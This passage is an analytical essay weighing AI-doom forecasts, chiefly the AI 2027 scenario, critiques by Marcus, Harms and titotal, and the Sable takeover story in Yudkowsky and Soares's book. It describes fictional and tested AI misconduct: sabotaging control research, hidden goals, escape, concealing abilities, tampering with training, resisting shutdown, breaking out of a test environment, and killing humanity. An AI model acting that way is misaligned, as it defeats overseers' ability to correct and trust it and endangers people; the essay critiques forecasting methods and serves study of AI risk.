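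The two writers use each other's methods when they discuss near-misses. The blogger thinks that weaker AIs would probably try something dreadful and fail before one capable of taking over the world appeared, and that people would respond by shutting such systems down. Harms splits this into five requirements: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He quotes the blogger's remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. Replacing the blogger's 60% with 33% would raise the blogger's final figure to 4.4%.

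But Harms's list is open to the same objection. People who had noticed a dangerous AI and united against it would be more likely than usual to win, so the later steps might be more than 80% likely. At 90% each, the five steps multiply to 59%, almost exactly the blogger's estimate. Harms's doubts about whether people would respond at all are more persuasive. When Harms asked what would count as a sufficient warning, the blogger suggested an AI committing a murder or running a long criminal enterprise. The Hugging Face incident was milder than that, and companies went on building more capable systems afterwards.

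Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the total should include. Harms would use only two stages. In the first, people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning. In the second, they build it and things might still go well. He argues that a ban prompted by fear of AI supports the book's view that the technology is dangerous, so it should not count as evidence against the book. The Harvard survey question about AI "developed unimpeded" made a similar separation.

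Harms thinks that anyone who gives less than a 5% chance of doom once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed. The blogger's figures imply a 2.9% chance (2.6% / 90%), but they include a 60% chance that people shut a misaligned AI down in time. If nobody could shut it down and his other figures stayed the same, the chance would be 7.2% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8), which is above Harms's threshold.

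## AI 2027: a forecast written as a story

Carlsmith set out his fears about AI as numbered premises. In April 2025, five writers turned similar fears into a story that starts in the present and has two endings, in one of which almost everyone dies by 2030. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered the story, *AI 2027*, as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive, which makes it a scenario forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on forecasting or AI policy, and Scott Alexander is a well-known blogger. Their group, the AI Futures Project, released a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

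Lifland summarized the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems that get better at writing code and begin to speed up the company's own research. Early in 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. By the end of that year, AI that improves AI has produced a superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the system is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

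In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on with its existing design. The United States and China sign a treaty and entrust it to a jointly designed AI, but both countries' systems have secretly been pursuing aims of their own. Robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI, which no longer needs people, releases a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work, and humanity survives.

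### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached the ending. They then scrapped the result and started again. They also drew on about 25 war games, in which participants played governments and companies. When the draft reached the strangest months of 2027, the team would stop writing, run several games and look for ideas in what had happened.

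Kokotajlo's favourite example of such an idea is the lie detector. In one game, the players asked their AIs to build a working one. Presidents could then check every day whether the other side's leaders were breaking a treaty. But the American president also used it to test the loyalty of officials, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team had not considered this before the game.

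More than 100 people commented on the drafts, most of them in a single round in December 2024. Alexander then rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The website credits the "fun parts of the story" to him and the boring parts to the others.

A story is much harder to revise than a numerical forecast. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, meaning he thought it as likely to come by then as later. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. In a comment quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo explained that it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later. The team still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or close to it. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2030. The team explained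 this in the first footnote, but many readers took the title as a firm date, and in November 2025 the team added a clarification to the front page.

### What separates a scenario forecast from fiction

In an interview for Jasmine Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), Kokotajlo said that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team tried to predict what would happen. He had seen the difference at an earlier workshop where participants had to write short stories about the future. Some wrote timelines with dates, while others invented a character and described a day in her life, with an AI husband. Kokotajlo considers most fiction dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly. Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about films.

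By this definition, AI 2027 is a forecast because of how its authors chose the events. Alexander's lively prose doesn't make it fiction, or make it more likely to come true. The events are evidence about the future only if the people who chose them have some skill at forecasting. Kokotajlo had shown some in 2021 with an earlier scenario that correctly predicted, among other things, broad American controls on the export of AI chips.

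The *AI 2027* team maintains that it was not trying to reach any particular ending, but readers cannot observe intentions, and some doubted this. Inference Magazine's mostly admiring review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends the text both as a forecast and as speculative fiction, but its author thought it read like a "backwards rationalisation" for how a singularity (a sudden runaway in AI progress) could happen. The team's account fits how they wrote the first draft, but they scrapped that draft and began again knowing where it had led. They also wrote the hopeful ending with its outcome already decided. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a version in which humanity survives without needing much luck, and could not make one seem realistic.

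Even a sincere forecaster who writes a story has to settle details that a probability table could leave open. In the scenario, Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, but Kokotajlo told Sun that he wasn't confident Vance would even run, and that the team had picked its best guess and moved on. The AI's goals are a more important example. Lifland recalls giving the goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because any specific guess about them is likely to be wrong.

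Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of "literally this scenario happening is extremely small", though he hopes that what happens will broadly resemble it. He thinks the way to correct any false impression of certainty is to have more scenarios. The team held a contest to encourage more, but it drew only about 15 entries, which he described as mostly very low quality.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

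Gary Marcus, who also wants AI to be regulated, made the best-known attack on the format in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He calls AI 2027 an effective thriller but a poor forecast that persuades through narrative technique. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he lists the devices it uses. The scene moves to the president's briefing when the reader might ask how a new AI system works. The language starts neutral and becomes emotional. Graphs and citations make the plot look like science, as in a Michael Crichton novel.

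Marcus's most substantial complaint is that AI 2027 doesn't explain how anyone would get from one of its five systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, to the next, though each is far more capable than the one before. For instance, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on data that other AIs produce, and the system gets "smarter every day". Marcus objects that this technique has worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to produce reliable data about, say, the outcome of a war. This objection would be just as strong if the forecast were written as a technical report.

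Marcus has no data on whether the storytelling persuades readers, but Lifland partly agrees with him. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a scenario partly because it would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and because people would read to the end. An experiment could test the effect by giving some readers a draft from before Alexander's rewrite and others a draft from after it. If readers of the livelier draft gave higher probabilities to the same events, the difference would be partly due to style.

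Marcus also tried to show how improbable the scenario is. He supposed that it needs eight conditions, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent:

0.05^8 = 0.000000000039, or about 4 in 100 billion

He concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Now keep the first condition at 5%, but give each of the other seven a 70% chance if all the earlier ones have happened:

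0.05 × 0.7^7 = 0.0041, or about 0.4%

The result is about 100 million times higher. The assumption of independence accounts for the difference, because each of the eight conditions could still have only a 5% chance when considered by itself. For example, the second might have a 70% chance if the first has happened and a 1.6% chance if it hasn't:

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.016 = 0.05, or 5%

Conditions are linked like this when they share a cause. If AI turns out to be easy to improve, several of the story's breakthroughs could come close together, and if it is hard to improve, perhaps none will. Marcus assumed independence "for simplicity", but he also wrote that everything later in the story depends on the first longshot happening.

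The 5% and 70% are not based on evidence, and the 0.4% only illustrates how much the assumption matters. With 50% for each of the last seven conditions, the total would be 0.04%, and with 90% it would be 2.4%. Marcus could reasonably defend a figure well below 0.4%, since some of his conditions, such as humanity giving up without a fight, do not become likely just because AI research has been fast. But 4 in 100 billion is an extreme case of the multiple-stage fallacy, because he can only reach it by being almost as doubtful about the eighth condition, after seven unlikely ones have been met, as he was about the first.

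Even if Marcus's multiplication gave a sound figure, it would apply only to this story on this schedule. As he says, a late breakthrough delays the whole timeline, so much of the probability that his multiplication removes from 2027 belongs to similar events in later years. He would not promise that AGI was more than ten years away. He and Kokotajlo agree that the exact plot is very unlikely to come true, so they disagree mainly about how likely other stories with the same ending are.

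### Too smooth and too exact

Max Harms, who criticised Bentham's Bulldog for being too hopeful, expects much the same catastrophe as the scenario but thinks it is flawed as a forecast. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls it "unrealistically smooth". The team kept asking what would most plausibly happen next, which leaves out surprises. People who plan building projects this way usually finish late for the same reason. Over 30 months there might be a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack or a scandal involving a chief executive. Harms argues that the worst surprises can slow AI down by more than the best ones can speed it up, and he predicted that people would look back on the scenario and find it too fast.

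Lifland's reply concedes much of this. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, he told AXRP, the most likely event for any given month is that nothing strange happens, and a writer who always chooses the most likely event ends up with a story that is too normal. From April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 33 months, so the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97^33 = 0.63, or 63%

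He thinks the team should probably have included more of these events. But any particular one would have been improbable, and critics would have singled it out as absurd. Anyone who writes a forecast as a story faces this problem, because they have to choose a specific surprise instead of just giving the 63%.

The dates drew a more technical criticism. They rested partly on a model of "time horizons", a measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. The team gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before. On that assumption, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes six months:

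| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years |
| 5% | 10 years |
| 1% | 50 years |

(The time is six months divided by the percentage in the first column.) Lifland expects some such curve because an AI that is better than people at everything would be better at tasks of any length, so its horizon would have no limit. But this doesn't determine which row of the table to use, and he says he set the rate largely by intuition.

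A blogger called titotal pointed out that many different curves fit the past data, found errors in the model, and argued that people should not base life decisions on it. The team answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each, and corrected the model. The median date for an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

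The team argued that people cannot avoid betting on the future of AI when they decide, for example, whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model combined with "vibes" is better than vibes alone. This is a fair reply to people who would rather not put numbers on the future, and even a 30% chance of a superhuman AI programmer would matter to a law student. But it is a weaker defence of a story in which that programmer arrives in March 2027, when correcting a few mistakes could move the model's median by more than two years. A story can show only one date, and the forecasters' own uncertainty was wider still. According to Inference Magazine, Lifland's range for just one of the remaining steps, making the AI cheap and fast enough, ran from one month to four years.

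### How the predictions have fared

The team filled the story with dates and figures, so readers can check it against events. The team's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) does this and gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the story has leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

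| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June | October |
| Leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The team estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Almost half the numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. A simple average would have given 75%. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule, but noted that some had been easy because they were already true at the time of publication.

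In the story, AI reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would take about 51 months (33 / 0.65), or until mid-2029. This estimate assumes that the pace stays the same and that the later steps happen at all.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70% to 90%, with about 75% as their working figure. This doesn't prove that AI sped up between the two gradings, because the list of predictions had changed. According to the update, the team had removed older ones, including the coding-test scores from mid-2025, which were among the worst misses.

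In the August grading, the team also found a clear failure in the part of the story called "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The team saw no sign that this had happened. Harms had objected to that part in 2025, arguing that societies rarely change their minds all at once. The miss could be an example of good-story bias, since a sudden awakening makes a better scene than a gradual one, but a single miss is weak evidence of a pattern.

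In both cases the team graded its own work, and some of its choices greatly affected the results. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the team's original model, but at only 66% when compared with the curve the team had published, which contained an error. The team reported both figures and listed its failures, but an independent grader might have chosen other measures or dropped other predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred.

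Marcus's own predictions should be checked too. He expected systems like Agent-1 to remain demonstrations "for years", with engineers still fixing their faults, but within months one coding agent was bringing in over $500 million a year. He was more accurate about research. The team found that, at the end of 2025, AI was helping a good deal with coding but much less with the rest of AI research.

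The team's forecasts have since moved back towards the dates in the story. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. Part of the later change may be due to the question being clearer, since the August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

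On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this the team calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the story reaches five months later. They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028.

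METR's figure surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the team. They took the result as a sign that the model was wrong and changed their forecasts. But a result this unlikely under the model is also a reason to check the measurement, and METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

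Eleven days later, Naam (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Ramez Naam is a futurist and science-fiction novelist who had already argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI in the story can complete tasks 111 times as long as those it completes inside OpenAI and 114 times as long as those inside Google. Projections from METR's tests suggested that the best AI in September could handle tasks of almost 27 hours. According to Naam, the estimate for OpenAI's real work was about 12 minutes, or 133 times lower.

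A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, and Kokotajlo estimated in April that each doubling takes four months. At that rate, real work would reach the story's level a little over two years late. The delay would be longer if Naam is right that the horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's tests suggest.

The two findings can both be true. METR studied Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. The findings are also based on different measurements. An AI that can be trusted only with short tasks may still speed up a company if its staff give it thousands of them and check the results. But in the story, human researchers have stopped contributing by mid-2027. If the 12-minute figure is anywhere near right for the leading companies, that will be very hard to achieve by then.

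### What early accuracy says about the later steps

Early in the story, coding agents improve, revenue grows and data centres get larger, all of which anyone could predict by extending existing trends. Later events include a stolen model, a fraudulent treaty and a biological weapon. Accurate early predictions would be strong evidence for the later ones only if people who doubt the ending had expected the beginning to turn out differently.

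The reviewer for Inference Magazine expected very good coding agents very soon, but thought AI 2027 exaggerated how much they would speed up research. He argued that laboratories already have more ideas than they can test, so AI programmers would mostly be waiting for computing power. In the story, a superhuman coder makes AI research five times as fast, whereas he expected something between 20% faster and three times as fast. The team derives a speedup of 1.7 times from METR's report. That is already within his range, though AI has not yet reached the level he was discussing, which suggests that the lower end was too low. The figure is little evidence about the later systems in the story, which make research 250 and then 2,000 times as fast.

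Lifland thinks the early and later steps are closely linked. If AI soon learns to do all of a company's programming, that suggests a given amount of computing power and research produces a lot of progress, so the remaining steps should come quickly too. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people who expect a long wait usually do so because they think an AI could become superb at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report should not persuade people who hold this view.

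An invented example shows how modest the effect of early success can be. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that automated research will lead quickly to superintelligence, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. The reader's credence in a takeover is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155, or 15.5%

Suppose also that early predictions would be this accurate 80% of the time if the fast view is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, which raises the reader's credence in the fast view from 30% to about 41%, and in a takeover to about 19%. Someone who had agreed with Marcus that agents would stay unreliable for years should change their mind more, because their doubts began with the scenario's first step.

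The steps in the story that most resemble a film are not extrapolated from trends. Data on revenue or task length can't show whether an AI that controlled the world would kill people, so a reader could accept every date in the story and still expect a different ending. The team was never confident that the AI would kill people. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

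The theft of OpenBrain's model, which the story sets in early 2027, will be a better test of the forecast than another year of revenue figures. Harms shares the team's fears and agreed with its account of late 2026, but he doubted that China would risk its spies to steal a model that early.

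## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a fictional takeover inside an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has three parts. The first argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, the second tells a story in which AI kills everyone, and the third calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow the story's plot, whereas *AI 2027* offered its story as a best guess about the future.

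In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which develops its own aims, escapes, and quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers. It starts a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI for cures. Once its machines can keep running without people, humanity dies out.

The first part also uses fiction, and most of its chapters open with a parable. In one, gods compete by designing species, and the god of the apes announces that it has nearly won because its creature has a good brain. The other gods object that it has no claws or poison. The book also describes several possible futures for Mink, a chatbot trained to keep people chatting. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people to make them chat with it all day. In a stranger one, it prefers angry partners. The Mink stories illustrate the claim that training an AI to do one thing can leave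 it wanting something else.

### What the authors say Sable is for

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story as an illustration of how the future could go. It ties together the arguments of the first part, and they note that some people find the danger "a lot more real" when they picture one particular path. They set it in the near future because that was easier to write. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they also slowed Sable's rise because they think readers would have found a faster one less believable, though they consider it entirely possible. They call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

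So nobody can grade Sable's plot against events the way the *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario. If no AI ever behaves like Sable, Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say they never predicted that one would. By the same standard, they can't claim the Hugging Face incident as a success for the story.

### When an ending is easier to predict than the path

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident about the ending. They divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls", and Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their examples. Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but your ticket will almost certainly lose. Similarly, an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can follow each molecule. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) adds their comparison with the chess program Stockfish, which will beat any human, though we can't predict its moves.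 They think human extinction is also an easy call.

People have good grounds for those three predictions because most lottery tickets lose, physicists understand how heat flows, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. But when the path is uncertain, the ending can be uncertain too. For example, we can't trace next month's weather day by day or say whether it will rain on the last day.

The probability of an ending is a sum over every path that could lead there:

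P(ending) = sum of P(path) × P(ending given that path)

The website sketches three other ways such a story could begin. AI might make a breakthrough in how it learns or remembers, it might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm, or it might improve gradually with no breakthrough at all. Suppose someone does build superintelligence, and these paths have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. If extinction has a 95% chance on each path, it has a 95% chance overall, and we don't need to know which path the world will take. But if gradual progress gives people time to fix their mistakes, the chance on that path might be only 40%:

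0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73, or 73%

To justify calling extinction an easy call, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs evidence that extinction is likely on every path with a substantial chance of happening. Sable's story can't supply that evidence because it follows a single path, in so much detail that its exact plot might have a one-in-a-million chance. Even if extinction were certain to follow, that plot would add only 0.0001 percentage points to the total probability of extinction.

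*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. But novelists don't draw futures at random, and a writer who has already chosen an ending can write a hundred stories that reach it. A hundred futures drawn at random would be strong evidence if everyone died in all of them. If people survived in even 3% of possible futures, all hundred would end in extinction less than 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

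Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unconvinced readers to write a detailed story of their own. This is a better test than the book's own story because someone else chooses the events. In the authors' experience, hopeful stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The *AI 2027* team had similar trouble with its hopeful ending. But the authors rely on the arguments in the first part of the book to decide which stories are unrealistic, so the exercise can't independently confirm those arguments.

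Some people may put the risk near zero only because they can't imagine how a computer program could hurt anyone. Even a single coherent story of how it might happen can remove that reason, though it doesn't establish how likely the harm is.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) identifies three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether an attempted takeover would succeed, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. The chess comparison helps only with the second. Stockfish shows that a much stronger player wins, but people built it to try to win. Whether a superintelligence would try to defeat humanity is a separate question. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would.

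Quirk also searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found one such prediction that failed. Anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović would die in her 1972 plane crash, but she survived. The book mentions her as a reason for hope. One failure is compatible with a method that is right 99% of the time, but we can't estimate the success rate from this list, because many of the other examples are either well-known outcomes, such as how chess computers turned out, or claims about superintelligence that nobody can check yet.

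### Do the stories take the place of evidence?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for using stories in place of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and acknowledge at the start that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. In the book's chapter on why AI would have the wrong aims, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research". Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, calls the book partly "third-rate sci-fi". He notices that sceptics in the parables tend to scoff at a wiser, more worried character and then die horribly, but an author can write that ending whether or not the sceptic is right.

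Parables can also fail as explanations. In one, a king threatens to kill alchemists who can't turn lead into gold, but many try anyway. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reading the gold as superintelligence, which would make the parable a warning that companies are attempting the impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for alignment.

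That post goes too far in saying the book rests entirely on narrative arguments. The book explains how companies train AI, and it cites real tests. In one test, described by AI Frontiers, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a server that the programmers had forgotten to switch on, so it found a way to start the server itself. The book's comparison with evolution also draws on facts. People evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food, then invented sweeteners with no energy in them.

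The comparison may still be bad. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can shape a brain only through its genes, whereas AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They therefore expect training to give developers much closer control. This objection concerns how AI learns, not the book's use of parables.

These critics call the theory unfalsifiable because of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat present AI. If a chatbot is friendly, they reply that its makers trained it to seem friendly. If it flatters users or cheats on coding tasks, they count this as evidence for their theory. Collier's review for Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, similarly calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

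Both sides should judge this evidence by its likelihood ratio. A chatbot trained to please people would probably be friendly whether or not a more powerful version would be dangerous, so millions of pleasant conversations are weaker evidence of safety than Barnett and colleagues suggest. It would probably also flatter people in either case, so flattery is only weak evidence of danger. A commenter on the forum's copy of their essay argues that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. If so, observations of today's chatbots can't justify great confidence in either direction.

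Barnett and colleagues also rely on imagined cases. They dismiss the book's comparison of AI with growing dragons because dragons don't exist, but they support their own view with genetically enhanced humans, who don't exist either. These comparisons can explain a view but aren't evidence for it.

Collier's main complaint about the plot is that it depends on AI suddenly leaping from below human ability to far above it, which the book barely defends. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story that does not need an intelligence explosion. The AI, Sable, can't improve itself very much until people have already lost control.

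But the story does give Sable another kind of leap. Sable gets cleverer when it runs on more machines at once, and Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, complains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that this technique seems invented to produce the sudden danger the book predicts. He recommends the book as an introduction but finds the story "unnecessarily dramatic", and thinks each new twist gives readers another chance to dismiss it as crazy.

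Zvi Mowshowitz's sympathetic review of the book defends the plot. He says Google's Deep Think has since shown signs of the technique Alexander disliked. He also argues that the book deliberately makes takeover difficult for Sable to show that it would win anyway. He thinks real people would probably hand power to such an AI with almost no safeguards.

Handicapping a character proves little when the author also controls its opponents, just as someone playing both sides of a chess game can remove White's rook and still arrange for White to win. Sable also gets help at the points that Mowshowitz himself calls "hard steps". Its copies cooperate, it gains a large lead over other AIs, and people don't organise a response in time.

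Harms makes a stronger case when he leaves out Sable. He agrees that people would learn from weaker AI systems, but argues that the first AI able to take over the world would have to be safe on the first attempt, because nobody could correct a failure. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs have some power but not enough to take over, and they point out that companies have made chatbots more controllable by finding and fixing faults. The two sides therefore disagree about how well methods that work on weaker systems will work on stronger ones. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether safety methods developed on one generation of AI still work on the next.

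Mowshowitz and Quirk both worry that readers who find a hole in the plot will think they have refuted the whole book. Those readers would be wrong, because the book's argument doesn't depend on the plot. For the same reason, finding no holes doesn't give a reader more reason to accept the argument.

### The same ending with different details

AI in Context, a video series from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also covered the book's main arguments. The series' *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the main changes, made either for simplicity or to bring Sable closer to current AI.

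| In the book | In the video | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sable has a lasting, more human-like memory | Dropped | Simplicity |
| One mind thinks across a huge number of chips | Many separate copies | Both |
| It reasons mostly in lists of numbers | It reasons in words or parts of words | Both |
| It influences its next round of training by repeating certain thoughts | It retrains itself directly | Both |
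| It hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics | Dropped | Both |
| It tampers with a smaller version that Galvanic makes | Dropped | Simplicity |

The video partly addresses Alexander's complaint, because its plot works without the invented technique. It also supports the authors' claim that many of Sable's details don't matter to the story. But its makers set out to retell a story that ends in human extinction, so their version can't show that the real world would reach the same ending by a different path.

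Dropping Sable's memory removes a requirement, so it can't make the scenario less probable. But replacing one mind with many copies swaps one assumption for another, since the copies now have to cooperate. An AI that reasons in words may also be easier for its makers to monitor. A viewer may find the new version more familiar, but that doesn't show which version is more likely.

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a reference page for the video, discusses how realistic the story is and links parts of the plot to research, including tests in which AI models resisted being shut down. This research can support individual steps in the story, but the video can't. In 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, the presenter says he finished the book more worried than when he started. He couldn't get one of Soares's analogies, about a plane, out of his head, rather than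 anything Sable did.

### The survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the only before-and-after figures, which come from the Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. Soares then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves and could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

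The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The smallest possible rise in the median was therefore from 50% to 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

| Knew about the subject beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
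|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about it.) Newcomers may have moved more because they were hearing the arguments for the first time, which would be reasonable. The fall among experts comes from just two people. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have decided they had known less than they thought.

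People who choose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title may be unusually open to its message. Before the event began, the audience's median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Some of that gap may come from the passage of time and from the Harvard question's assumption that nobody interferes with AI companies. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, the matched results overstate the effect.

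Like the surveys of cinema audiences, this one had no comparison group, so the event may not explain the whole change. A comparison group still wouldn't have separated the effects of the talk, the conversation and the audience's questions. The paper describes the talk as a summary of the argument and doesn't mention Sable, so these figures aren't evidence that the fiction changed anyone's mind.

### Yudkowsky's own warning

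The book mostly respects the warning in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on fictional evidence. Sable appears only after the argument, so the story doesn't decide where the discussion starts. The story often mentions other tactics Sable could have used, and the book openly calls Sable's route arbitrary.

Yudkowsky also argued in the essay that any influence on our beliefs other than evidence does harm on average. The book has more trouble meeting this stricter standard. He and Soares now use a story partly because it can make the danger feel more real, and they adjusted the speed of its events to what readers would believe. Telling readers that the details are invented is honest, but according to the essay, it doesn't fully protect them from the story's influence.

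Researchers could test the effect of the Sable story by giving half of a group of readers only the first part of the book and the other half the first two parts. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each step in the argument and of extinction overall. If the story helps people understand the argument, estimates for particular steps should differ between the groups. If only the overall estimate is higher among those who read the story, it has probably made extinction seem likelier without giving readers a reason to think so.

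## How forecasters test an AI scenario claim by claim

A reader can accept or reject the story of Sable without saying which part decided it. Forecasters try to prevent this by splitting a scenario into claims that will each turn out true or false, then asking people who disagree to give each claim a probability. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute did this with 22 people who disagreed about AI. GPT-4 had just come out, so their forecasts reflect an earlier stage of the technology.

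### Opponents who looked for questions that would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change each side's views. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject and worried about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had suggested many of them.

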